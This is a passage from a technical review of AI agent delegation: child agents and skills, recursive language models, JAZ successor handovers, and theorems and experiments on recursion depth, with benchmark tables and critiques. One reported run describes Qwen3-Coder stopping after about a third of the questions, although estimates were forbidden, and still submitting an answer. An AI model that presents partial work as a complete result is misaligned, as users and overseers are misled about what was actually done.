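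Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still objected to several agents writing at once but endorsed having one agent write while others advise or criticize. Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe. The review works best when the reviewer has not seen the coding agent's history, because it then has a short context and can question instructions that the coding agent simply followed.

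This is an exception to Yan's earlier principle that agents should share their full histories. It is compatible with Anthropic's advice to divide by context, since a reviewer can judge much of a finished change without knowing how the programmer made it. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that did see the history, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Devin can now act as a manager that divides a large task among child Devins. Cognition had to correct these managers' tendency to give overly detailed instructions when they had little context on the code, and to write as if the children had the same context they did. A good brief should therefore include plenty of facts and fewer instructions on method. The child Devins presumably write code too, and Yan does not explain how that fits with keeping all writing in one agent.

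### Anthropic's advice to fold children back in

The most recent case for delegating less is from Anthropic, whose own products delegate heavily. In *Building agents* (22 October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises companies to consider merging many of their child agents back into one agent with skills. A skill is a stored package of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent sees a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions into its context only when it needs them.

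The advice concerns companies where each team has built its own child agent, so the system copies the organisation chart. One company had about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service agent, and its replies were slow and inconsistent in tone. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with skills often gave better results than child agents or one enormous prompt, often at lower cost. One customer found the single agent about twice as fast, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the article.

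Anthropic would keep child agents under any of three conditions:

- A single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, in fresh contexts that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

The evidence is hard to assess because Anthropic does not name the companies and uses the article to promote its own kit for making the change. Customer service is also poorly suited to delegation, because one conversation can involve an invoice, a delivery and a return for the same order.

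Folding in a child agent can also introduce errors. KIberblick describes a support agent that became faster but began answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of consulting the shipping specialist as before. Anthropic therefore suggests collecting about ten test tasks with known good results, folding in one child at a time and running every task more than once. In one example, a new error appeared in only one of two runs.

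### Running a skill inside a child

A parent agent can follow a skill's instructions in its own context or have a child follow them in the child's context. Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared the two methods on SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 long tasks with human-written skill packages.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues expected a child agent to do well only if the package had a contract stating what the child needs and what it must return. For example, the contract for a package that processes security findings specifies the input as the path of a scanner's report, the required severity and the columns wanted, and the output as a list of records with eight named fields. Few of the original packages were this specific, so the researchers made new ones. They ran GPT-5.3 Codex three times on every task and had other models turn the successful runs into step-by-step instructions with contracts.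 This worked for 64 tasks, which they used to compare the two methods.

With the original packages, loading the skill worked at least as well as using a child for every model. With the new packages, children did better, and the smaller models gained most. Children also lost less accuracy when the researchers filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. In a further test, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did best when the main agent loaded the entries that helped it find a skill and children carried out the skills.

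The experiment does not show that contracts alone caused the difference, because the new packages also contained more step-by-step instructions. Those instructions came from successful runs on the same tasks, which a developer would not have for new work. Still, the results are compatible with Anthropic's advice. A child responsible for a subject such as "shipping" has no definite input or output and may need much of the customer's conversation, whereas a child that turns a scanner's report into a list needs almost none of it.

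### Which tasks are worth delegating

The independence of the parts probably matters most. A parent can check it by asking whether one child could finish its part properly without knowing what another child decides. Reading tasks are usually independent. Children that only read may miss a connection, but they cannot leave a project in an inconsistent state. Writing tasks are independent if the parent has settled the interfaces beforehand, but not if two children both have to decide the same unresolved data model, an example from UT Austin's slides.

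The parent should also compare how many tokens it must share with how many it avoids reading. If a child reads w tokens, the parent's context grows by a brief of b tokens and a report of r tokens instead of by w. With w = 60,000, b = 1,000 and r = 1,500, the parent saves 57,500 tokens. If the child needs 40,000 tokens of background to understand the job, most of the saving disappears, and a fork or a single agent makes more sense. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests delegating when a question requires reading dozens of files.

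Whether to delegate also depends on how easily the parent can check the result. Yan points out that the best-known demonstrations with large numbers of agents, such as building a web browser or a C compiler, had a simple test of success that most real software lacks. In research, citing a source for each claim makes a report easier to check, because the parent can open the cited page without repeating the search. If the parent can check a report only by redoing the work, it has to either trust the child or lose most of what it saved by delegating.

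In the sales example, checking the store records is a good task to delegate. It needs only a short brief, it does not depend on the search through the code, and the root can open Store 14's file to confirm the duplicate sales. The root should repair the import itself, because the change is small and depends on the reports from A and B, which are already in its context.

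## Recursive calls over text too long for one context window

A parent normally reads a task before dividing it, but it cannot do so when the input alone is longer than its context window, as a thousand web pages or a large codebase can be. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) proposed that the harness store such an input as a variable in a programming session instead of showing it to the model. The model then writes code that reads parts of the input, calls models on pieces of it and combines their answers. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the results described here come from the May 2026 revision.

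### How the loop works

The session runs Python and keeps its variables from one turn to the next. In simplified form, with P as the input, the procedure is:

```
rlm(P):
    session = new Python session with context = P
    add the function llm_query to session
    history = [description of context]
    repeat:
        code    = model(history)
        output  = run code in session
        history = history + code + start of output
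        if session contains a final answer:
            return the final answer
```

The root model first receives a description of the input P, which gives its length, a short sample and instructions for reading the rest. After that, the history grows only by the code the model writes and the beginning of the code's output. If each turn adds at most c tokens and the context window holds K, the root model has room for about K/c turns, however long P is. GPT-5, the main model in the experiments, has a window of 272,000 tokens, which allows about 136 turns at 2,000 tokens each. The code in any one turn can call models on thousands of pieces of the input.

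Gandhi and colleagues' Python interface also lets a parent start children in a loop. In a recursive language model, the user's whole input is also stored in a variable, so the root can pass on any part of it without reading or retyping it. The answer is stored in a variable too, and can be longer than the model could write in one reply.

In the standard version, which has depth 1, the root calls `llm_query`, which sends one prompt to a model and returns the reply. The child has no tools and no second turn, so it is not an agent. At greater depths the root can also call `rlm_query`, which gives a child its own Python session with a piece of the input as its variable. At depth 0 the root has a Python session but cannot call a model from it.

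### One question, step by step

OOLONG is a benchmark in which the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. One input lists 3,182 general-knowledge questions, such as "What is a tonne?", each with a date and a user number. Each answer belongs to one of six categories, but the input does not show which one. The task is to decide whether "description and abstract concept" is more common than, less common than, or as common as "numeric value". A model has to understand every question to categorize it, so a keyword search is not enough.

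The root first prints a few lines to learn the format. It could then write:

```
categories = ("numeric value, entity, location, abbreviation, "
              "human being, description and abstract concept")
lines  = [x for x in context.split("\n") if "Instance:" in x]
counts = {}

for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    batch  = lines[i:i+100]
    reply  = llm_query("Give the category of each question, one per "
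                       "line. Categories: " + categories + "\n"
                       + "\n".join(batch))
    labels = reply.strip().split("\n")
    if len(labels) != len(batch):
        print("Wrong number of labels, starting at line", i)
    for label in labels:
        counts[label] = counts.get(label, 0) + 1

print(counts)
```

This makes 32 calls, and each child reads about 4,000 tokens. The root receives six totals, compares two of them and stores the answer. Python does the counting, which models do unreliably over long texts, and the children interpret the text.

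In the published run on this question, the root model, Qwen3-Coder, first wrote a function that made a separate call for every line. It then switched to batches of 30, and the published code stops after about a thousand questions, although the task forbids estimates. That step made 382 calls, and the run cost $0.38. The answer, "less common", was correct but seems to be based on a third of the lines.

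### Scores and costs

Zhang and colleagues used four main benchmarks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp-Plus has 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens.
- OOLONG has 50 questions on inputs of 131,000 tokens.
- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions on inputs of 32,000 tokens, and asks for every pair of users who meet some condition. Its score, F1, falls for missing pairs as well as for wrong ones.

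The table gives scores, with the average cost per question and its standard deviation where the paper reports them. All rows used GPT-5 except Claude Code, which used Claude Opus 4.1. The recursive runs used GPT-5-mini as the child model.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 24.0 ($0.13 ± 0.07) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14 ± 0.02) | 0.1 ($0.16 ± 0.10) |
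| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31 ± 1.46) | 70.5 ($0.57 ± 0.10) | 46.0 ($0.13 ± 0.01) | 0.1 ($0.13 ± 0.09) |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25 ± 0.54) | 84.0 ($2.03 ± 1.49) | 48.0 ($0.98 ± 0.55) | 6.5 ($2.99 ± 1.16) |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18 ± 0.56) | 88.0 ($0.44 ± 0.90) | 36.0 ($0.37 ± 0.42) | 43.9 ($0.69 ± 1.16) |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11 ± 0.10) | 91.3 ($0.99 ± 1.22) | 56.0 ($0.43 ± 0.85) | 58.0 ($0.33 ± 0.20) |
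| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 ($0.15 ± 0.30) | 92.0 ($0.55 ± 0.69) | 56.5 ($1.10 ± 3.25) | 65.5 ($0.33 ± 0.44) |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15 ± 0.27) | 92.0 ($0.51 ± 0.54) | 58.0 ($0.51 ± 0.54) | 76.0 ($0.39 ± 0.32) |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents do not fit in its context window. Much of the improvement on this benchmark came from moving the input out of the context. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, also scored zero with the documents in its prompt, but it scored 94.0 with the same documents in a file. The recursive model scored lower than that at every depth. On CodeQA, moving the input to a file raised OpenCode's score from 18.0 to 64.0.

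On OOLONG-Pairs, by contrast, the coding agents scored below 7 even with the input in a file, while the recursive model scored 58.0 at depth 1. The program, rather than a model, can do most of the pairwise comparison of users that the task requires. In one run, children sorted 787 questions into categories in batches of 100, Python picked out the 131 users who met the condition, and two nested loops listed all 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs. The number of model calls grows with the number of lines, and only the Python step, which takes little compute, grows with the number of pairs.

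The cost of recursive runs varies widely. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the standard deviation is about three times the mean. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median recursive run was cheaper than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the root had trouble finding an answer pushed the average above it. Recursion can be cheap because the root skips most of the text. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents for one BrowseComp-Plus question would cost $1.50 to $2.75, while the average recursive run cost $0.99. One of the cheapest runs cost $0.08. Its question described a town festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 guessed likely dishes and places, searched 8.3 million tokens for those words, found the right article and made three model calls on it.

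Deeper recursion helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs and made little difference elsewhere. For Qwen3-Coder, going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68.0 but lowered OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's losses to its frequent syntax errors, which spread when the children also write code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent reproduction with two other models, also found that recursion beyond depth 1 made results worse.

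### Removing the calls to child models

If the gain comes from the Python session, an agent with the session but no children should do about as well. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, argue that such an agent largely does, and that recursion is not the main reason recursive language models work. They reran the method at Apple with the same two models and three of the same benchmarks. The table compares their scores with the original ones, both without and with calls to child models.

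| Model and benchmark | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 58.0 → 62.0 | 65.2 → 59.5 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 → 91.3 | 89.7 → 86.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 36.0 → 56.0 | 50.5 → 53.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 66.0 → 56.0 | 53.8 → 59.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 → 44.7 | 36.3 → 37.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 43.5 → 48.0 | 39.1 → 45.7 |

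In four of the six comparisons, the two teams disagree about whether the calls help or hurt. CodeQA and OOLONG have only 50 questions each, so a difference of 8 points is four questions, and most of these differences could be chance. OOLONG is the only benchmark where child models helped both root models in both papers, but the gain with GPT-5 fell from 20 points in Zhang and colleagues' paper to 2.5 points in the rerun.

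This pattern fits what the tasks require. In BrowseComp-Plus and CodeQA, a program can usually search for the relevant passage, and the root can print and read it without child calls. In OOLONG, a model has to understand each line, so a root without children has to use keyword rules or print everything into its own context. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where the original paper reports gains from child calls for both models. Their critique therefore seems right for search tasks but less well supported for questions that depend on every line.

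The paper also proposes an alternative, SRLM, which runs eight attempts in parallel and keeps those that agree on the most common answer. From these it selects the attempt with the best combination of stated confidence and short reasoning. With GPT-5 and no child calls, SRLM scored 74.1 on CodeQA, 94.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and 60.7 on OOLONG, better than a single recursive run on all three. However, eight attempts use roughly eight times as many tokens as one, and the paper compares running time rather than price. By the paper's definitions, the attempts that remain after the vote all have the same answer, so choosing among them could change the result only if the vote was tied. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from voting, which can be combined with recursion. Adding child calls to SRLM raised its OOLONG score with GPT-5 to 65.5 but lowered the other two.

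Recursion may also be a poor choice when the input fits comfortably in the window. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the recursive model often did worse than the plain model on inputs under 131,000 tokens. Recursion also helped less with long documents and dialogues than with code and tables. Zhang and colleagues found that the recursive model overtook GPT-5 at about 16,000 tokens, but they used synthetic tasks that suit a program well.

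Some of the losses come from models using the session badly. *Recursive Language Models* (2026), by Prime Intellect, an AI company that is building on the method, reports tests with GPT-5-mini. The recursive version did worse than the plain model on mathematics problems, although it had the same Python libraries and could have solved them the same way. It also did worse on web research until the prompt advised it to split the question and have child models search for the parts. Only the children can use the search tools in Prime Intellect's version, which keeps the long web pages out of the root's context.

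Similar advice helped on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems with many dependent steps. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with recursion, and 65.6% with recursion and detailed hints on dividing the work. Without the hints, recursion lowered the score on mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% but raised the score on chess from 36.6% to 93.0%. Giving GPT-5.2 similar hints without recursion lowered its overall score to 28.6%, so the hints alone did not produce the gain.

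### Failures the developers list

Zhang and colleagues include a list of things that did not work:

- A prompt written for GPT-5 did not suit Qwen3-Coder, which made thousands of calls for basic tasks until they added a warning about cost.
- Small models such as Qwen3-8B could not program well enough to manage the session.
- Some reasoning models used up their output limit on thinking before they finished an answer.
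- The calls ran one after another, which made runs slow.
- Models confused a final answer with a step on the way to it, and sometimes submitted their plan as the answer.

The last failure occurred in a run on OOLONG-Pairs that cost $1.12. Qwen3-Coder built the complete list of pairs in a variable during its first turn. It tried to return the variable but did not accept its own answer, and then repeated the whole classification several times with new child calls. When the harness asked for an answer, the model wrote an incorrect one from its own context instead of returning the stored list.

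Training reduced such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,250 recursive runs by Qwen3-Coder on unrelated long-document tasks, discarded runs that scored zero or had only one turn, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the roughly 1,000 that remained. They trained it only on the root's turns, reasoning that answering a child's prompt is ordinary work for a language model. They also had to correct the examples, because 16% of the turns misused the final-answer command. Qwen3-8B's scores rose by a median of 28% in relative terms over the four benchmarks, and its runs became more than three times as fast. The training took 48 hours of computing on H100 chips. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, and its gains carried over from short texts to much longer ones.

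### Children with files and a shell

A bare model call can use only the text in its prompt. A child run this way to check a function in a codebase cannot open another file to see where that file calls the function. In the Recursive Agent Harness of Lumer and colleagues, every child is therefore a full agent. It plans before acting, reads and searches files, runs commands, searches the web and can start its own children, to a default depth of three. The children write their results to a shared output file, and the parent's script combines them.

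Lumer and colleagues tested the harness on 199 OOLONG questions with inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens, using GPT-5 for the parent and the children. It scored 81.4% (95% confidence interval 76.0 to 86.5). They compared this with GPT-5 scores that Weili Cao and colleagues had published on the same benchmark: 59.2% for the model alone, 64.4% for a recursive language model and 71.8% for Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the harness scored 89.8%.

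Lumer and colleagues attribute the improvement of almost 10 points over Codex to the harness, since the model was the same. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show that files and a shell made the difference. They did not run a version whose children were bare model calls, and another team obtained the 64.4% with its own prompts and settings. If that team followed the original paper, its children also used the weaker GPT-5-mini. On OOLONG, a child mostly sorts short pieces of text into categories, which hardly requires a shell. Lumer and colleagues suggest that a child can check its own reading against a text search, but they do not measure how often this corrects an error. They also did not measure cost, and a full agent takes several turns where a bare call takes one.

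The average also combines very different results for short and long inputs. The GPT-5 version averaged about 93% over the seven groups of questions with inputs up to 64,000 tokens, and about 66% over the six groups from 131,000 tokens upward. More than half of the questions therefore had inputs that fit easily in one context window. At 4 million tokens, the harness beat Codex's 71.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but scored 66.7% with GPT-5, so the claim by Lumer and colleagues that it beat Codex even at that length is true only of the Claude version. Codex's figure is also an average over all lengths, so it does not show how Codex did on the longest texts. These questions are a weak test of whether full agents as children are worth their cost for work on code or mixed collections of files, though they may well be.

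### Handing the rest of a task to a successor

Recursive language models deal with an input that is too long from the start. An agent's own history can also outgrow the context window, and it may not divide into separate parts. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats that history as another variable. In its framework, JAZ, the model's code can access everything the model sees, including the user's instructions and the record of its own turns, and can start a child agent with a single function, `invoke`.

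When an agent's context is 70% full, JAZ tells it to hand over all remaining work and shows it a template. In simplified form, the agent writes:

```
return invoke(
    instructions          = instructions,
    guidance              = guidance,
    prev_history          = prev_history + __history__,
    prev_progress_summary = "Finished tasks 1 to 19. ...",
    next_steps            = "Continue with task 20."
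)
```

Programmers call this a tail call, because the caller only has to return the result afterwards. Each agent in the chain takes over the whole remaining task. The names `instructions` and `prev_history` refer to objects already in the computer's memory, so the agent passes on hundreds of thousands of tokens by writing a few words. The successor sees a summary and up to 50,000 characters of the old history, and can search the rest with code, whereas compaction would keep only the summary.

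Li and colleagues tested this on StuLife, a simulation of a student's academic year with 1,284 tasks in a fixed order. A run takes 3,000 to 5,000 model calls. The benchmark grades 939 of the tasks, and 207 of those need information from more than 50 tasks earlier (labelled "distant recall" in the table). All the agents used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed and the average cost of a complete run.

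| Method | All graded tasks | Distant recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent for each task, no memory | 52.5 | 24.8 | $4.40 |
| Successors, but prompt and history not available as variables | 63.3 | 38.5 | $13.80 |
| Letta, an agent with a searchable memory, less searching | 71.0 | 61.5 | $45.10 |
| Letta, more searching | 72.8 | 66.6 | $93.80 |
| JAZ | 74.1 | 72.5 | $15.60 |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because Li and colleagues built that version from JAZ and changed as little else as possible. Its agents had to copy the instructions into each successor's brief and keep their own record of what had happened. Copying introduced losses at each handover. If an instruction had a 97% chance of surviving each one, for example, its chance of surviving 65 would be 0.97⁶⁵, or about 14%. In nearly every run, the agents eventually stopped keeping the record because the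 instruction to keep it had disappeared or become garbled. Its distant-recall scores also varied more than JAZ's, ranging from 28.5% to 57.0% over six runs, compared with 68.1% to 76.8% for JAZ.

One exam question asked about a fictional protocol from a lecture 291 tasks earlier. In a typical JAZ run, an agent reached the question after 65 handovers. It searched the full history for the protocols' names in one turn and answered correctly in the next. JAZ got this question right in 5 of 6 runs, Letta in 4 of 12, and the version without the variables in none of 12. Letta's search tool ranks results by similarity, and it returned the exam question itself and messages about protocols with similar names.

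JAZ outperformed Letta only on tasks that required distant recall. On the other 732 graded tasks, JAZ and the better Letta version both passed about 75%, but JAZ cost much less. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to Letta. Li and colleagues rewrote StuLife's tools to suit agents that write code, and most of the prompts they tried with Letta made it search endlessly. The JAZ agents had instructions to search their history whenever they were unsure. An agent still has to notice that it is missing information and know which words to search for, which is easier when an exam question names the protocol than when the agent has forgotten a promise.

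A chain like this exceeds the depth caps in ordinary coding agents. With Claude Code's default limit of three levels, it would stop after three handovers, even though only one agent works at a time. JAZ lets users set a spending limit that applies to an agent and all its successors, which would stop a runaway chain without limiting its length in advance.

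## How many levels of delegation help

Harnesses differ widely in how deeply they let agents delegate. Claude Code allows three levels by default, Codex began with one, and a typical JAZ run in the previous section reached its exam question after 65 handovers. In theory, very deep recursion lets a model with a small context carry out computations that no shallow arrangement can. But in tests with untrained models, a second level has often made results worse.

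### A model that can call itself

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a form of delegation simple enough to prove theorems about. Its recursive model is a language model with two extra commands. `call` pauses the current context and starts a new one that contains only the text of a subtask. `return` deletes the current context and adds a single answer to the parent context. A child can make its own calls. Only one context is active at a time, and the program stores the paused ones.

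Two quantities describe a run on an input of length n. The local context size S(n) is the length of the longest single context, including the input if the call has to read it. The depth D(n) is the largest number of contexts open at once, including the root, so D = 1 means no calls and D = 2 corresponds to depth 1 in coding agents. Neither quantity limits the total number of calls.

The theorems apply to long computations, not long inputs. If a call has to read an entire file, recursion cannot make its context shorter than the file. The recursive language models in the previous section avoid this limit by keeping the input in a variable, which the basic model here does not have.

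### What each depth can compute

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes, and EXPTIME those it can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. Each class contains the one before it, and most researchers believe that all three differ. Yang and colleagues prove the following:

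| Depth | Problems the model can solve with context S(n) | If S(n) is polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Those that take about S(n) steps, and none that take much more than S(n)² | P |
| A fixed number of levels | Those that need memory of about S(n), written SPACE(S(n)) | PSPACE |
| Unlimited | Those that take up to 2^O(S(n)) steps | EXPTIME |

Without calls, every token of reasoning stays in the context, so a context of S tokens holds at most S tokens of work. To produce each token, the model attends to at most S earlier ones, so the whole run takes roughly S² operations, which is polynomial if S is.

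With one level of calls, the model can discard old work. A child carries out part of the computation and returns a description of the current state, and the parent starts a new child from that description. In the proof, a description takes up to N tokens and a child works for 2N steps before returning, so no context grows much beyond 3N tokens however long the computation runs. Compaction works the same way, and both methods require everything that still matters to fit into one description.

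A few more levels do not raise that limit. A conventional program could simulate all the agents by storing only the open contexts. Four open contexts of S tokens each take 4S tokens of memory, so a program with memory proportional to S could solve any problem the agents can.

With unlimited depth, the model can recompute any part of the state instead of storing it. Suppose a computation changes one numbered memory cell at each step, and the model needs to know what cell 40 contains after step 1,000,000. It first checks whether the last step changed that cell. If not, it asks a child what the cell contained after step 999,999, and the child does the same. Each question consists of the input and two numbers, and a number as large as 2^S has only about S binary digits, so every context stays short even if the computation takes exponentially many steps and fills exponentially many cells. But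 the chain of open calls can become as long as the computation.

A more elaborate harness would not extend this limit. There are only 2^O(S) possible contexts of at most S tokens, so a program could build a table of the answers to every possible call in exponential time. Adding controllers or specialized agents cannot solve anything outside that table, as long as their models and tools run in at most exponential time.

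Depth limits of 1, 3 and 10 all belong in the middle row of the table. The argument about stored contexts also applies to depths that grow with the input, since n levels of n² tokens each take n³ tokens of memory, which is still polynomial. The theorems therefore show an advantage over summarizing only at depths far beyond any product's, and they are no reason to prefer three levels to one.

Yang and colleagues conclude that recursion of constant depth offers no advantage over managing a single context. This is true of what a model could compute if its summaries were perfect, but real summaries lose facts, as in the "Medusa mushroom" run. The theorems also do not cover how the two methods differ in accuracy, speed or price.

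### A puzzle solved by backtracking

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets a list of conditions. In one of the puzzles that Yang and colleagues use, five scientists each decide whether to join a project:

1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.
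5. Carol does not join or Eve does not.

Backtracking fixes one decision at a time and goes back when a condition fails. As a tree of calls, the search looks like this:

```
root: can all five conditions hold?
├── Alice joins
│   ├── Carol joins            condition 4 fails: No
│   └── Carol does not join    condition 2 fails: No
└── Alice does not join
    ├── Carol joins            condition 1 fails: No
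    └── Carol does not join    condition 3 fails: No
```

Each call holds the puzzle, the decisions so far and the conditions those decisions leave open. It returns "Yes" if the decisions already meet every condition and "No" if they break one. Otherwise it picks another person and calls itself with that person joining. If that call returns "No", it calls itself again with the person not joining. Here both branches fail, so the root call returns "No".

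With n variables, the tree is at most n levels deep but can contain 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 calls, including the root. For 15 variables, that is 65,535 calls. If each call used 1,000 tokens, the search could take 65 million tokens in total, but the contexts open at any one time would hold at most 16,000. A model that wrote out the search as one transcript would need to fit all 65 million in its context.

Satisfiability does not strictly need this depth, however. A single agent could test each combination of decisions in turn, as if counting in binary, and its notes would need only one digit per variable. Recursion makes the search easier to organize and lets it skip whole branches, but satisfiability is in PSPACE, so one context with good notes is enough in principle. By contrast, deciding who can force a win in Go on boards of any size is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so if PSPACE and EXPTIME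 differ, no fixed number of levels with polynomial context can solve it.

### Experiments with satisfiability and Go

For the satisfiability test, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on searches that a conventional backtracking program produced. The training puzzles had at most 30 conditions and 15 variables. On 100 new puzzles at each level of difficulty, the model answered 98% of the easy ones correctly, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions. The far larger Qwen3-235B scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4% with ordinary prompting. Guessing would score 50%.

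The 64% is probably better than chance, since the margin of error is about 9 points either way. But the larger models had no training on these searches, so the comparison does not separate the effect of recursion from that of training.

The Go experiment does separate them. The researchers trained three versions of a very small model, with 3.18 million parameters, from scratch to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. All three learned from the same searches by an exact solver. One version wrote everything into a single transcript, as in ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Another used PENCIL, an earlier method that keeps one context but erases finished reasoning and retains its result. The third used recursive calls.

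| Version | Search reproduced exactly (%) | The same, on longer searches (%) | Right winner by a valid search (%) | Longest context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | 73.4 | 1.0 | 81.6 | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0 | 5.6 | 90.6 | 595 |
| Recursive calls | 91.8 | 38.5 | 96.9 | 54 |

The tests on longer searches used separate models trained only on short searches. All three versions named the right winner more than 96% of the time on ordinary positions when correct answers counted even if the search was invalid. A model can get a yes-or-no answer right without searching properly, so the stricter measures are better evidence of whether it learned the method.

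Because PENCIL also discards finished work, the gap between it and the recursive version suggests that hiding the parent's text from the child helps a model learn, beyond saving space. The experiment does not test the theorem about unlimited depth, because a 4×4 board has a fixed number of positions and complexity classes describe how the resources needed grow with problem size.

### What the theorems leave open

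The theorems show that suitable model weights exist, but not that training would find them. The proofs also supply the decomposition, in which each subproblem is to work out what a cell contained one step earlier. That decomposition doesn't help an agent that has to repair a program. In both experiments, a solver chose how to divide the problem, and the models learned to imitate it. Neither the proofs nor the experiments show whether a model can find a good way to divide an unfamiliar task.

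The proofs also assume that every call returns the right answer. In the Go test, the longer searches contained 316 contexts on average. If a model handled each context correctly 99.7% of the time, it would reproduce about 39% of such searches (0.997³¹⁶), close to the measured 38.5%. At the same accuracy, a search ten times as long would succeed less than 0.01% of the time. The actual success rate could be lower, because the researchers measured each token with the correct earlier text in front of the model, so an early mistake could not cause later ones.

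Yang and colleagues answer that errors would also accumulate in a single transcript of the same length, and that deleting a child's reasoning keeps its mistakes away from other calls. But a wrong answer still reaches the parent. In the puzzle, a false "Yes" from any call ends the search with the wrong result. A false "No" makes the parent abandon a branch that may contain the only solution, and the parent can't check the child's reasoning because it has been deleted.

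The third gap is the amount of computation required. Calls in the basic model do not share results, so they repeat work. For a computation of T steps, the proof's upper bound on the number of calls grows as 4^T, which is about a trillion at 20 steps. Saving every answer in external storage would reduce the total to exponential in S(n), which is still too much for any large problem.

### A test of depth 2 without training

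In March 2026, Daren Wang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong tried a second level of delegation on ordinary models in *Think, But Don't Overthink*. Wang ran Zhang and colleagues' software with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, on two benchmarks: OOLONG, with texts of up to 65,536 tokens, and S-NIAH, a simple retrieval task in which the model has to find one fact in a long irrelevant text. The table gives scores in percent.

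| Model and benchmark | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Much of DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% may come from better formatting, though Wang presents it as evidence that one level of recursion helps with complex tasks. In an appendix, Wang describes a run in which plain DeepSeek scored 0 out of 20. The model had found the answers but gave them in long explanations instead of writing "Answer: number" as the benchmark requires. Kimi K2, which did follow the format, did best with no recursion.

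The evidence that depth 2 is worse than depth 1 is also weak. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions, so each question is worth 5 percentage points. DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG equals less than two questions, and Kimi's equals one. The fall from 100% to 70% on S-NIAH is harder to attribute to chance, but it compares depth 2 with no recursion. Wang argues that the effects are large enough to make the conclusions robust. That seems right for S-NIAH but too strong for the difference between depth 1 and depth 2.

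The difference in running time is much clearer. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question without recursion, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Token use fell from about 25,200 per question at depth 1 to about 20,100 at depth 2. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early while others were stuck in calls that ran one after another.

The logs contain some odd failures. When asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 answered after 260 seconds with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and were unrelated to the text. In an OOLONG run that lasted more than 12 minutes, DeepSeek labelled and counted the items in a long written derivation and started further calls to check answers it already had. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer, instead of the answer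 itself. This also happened at depth 1, so deeper recursion is not the only cause.

### Why a second level fails without training

At depth 2, a child has to write working code, decide whether to delegate again, and submit its answer in the right form, instead of just answering one prompt. It can therefore fail in all the ways the root can.

This fits the losses that Zhang and colleagues traced to Qwen3-Coder's syntax errors. The model's score on questions about code fell from 56% at depth 1 to 54% at depth 2 and 44% at depth 3. But its score on web research questions rose, which shows that a second level can still help when the errors are not decisive.

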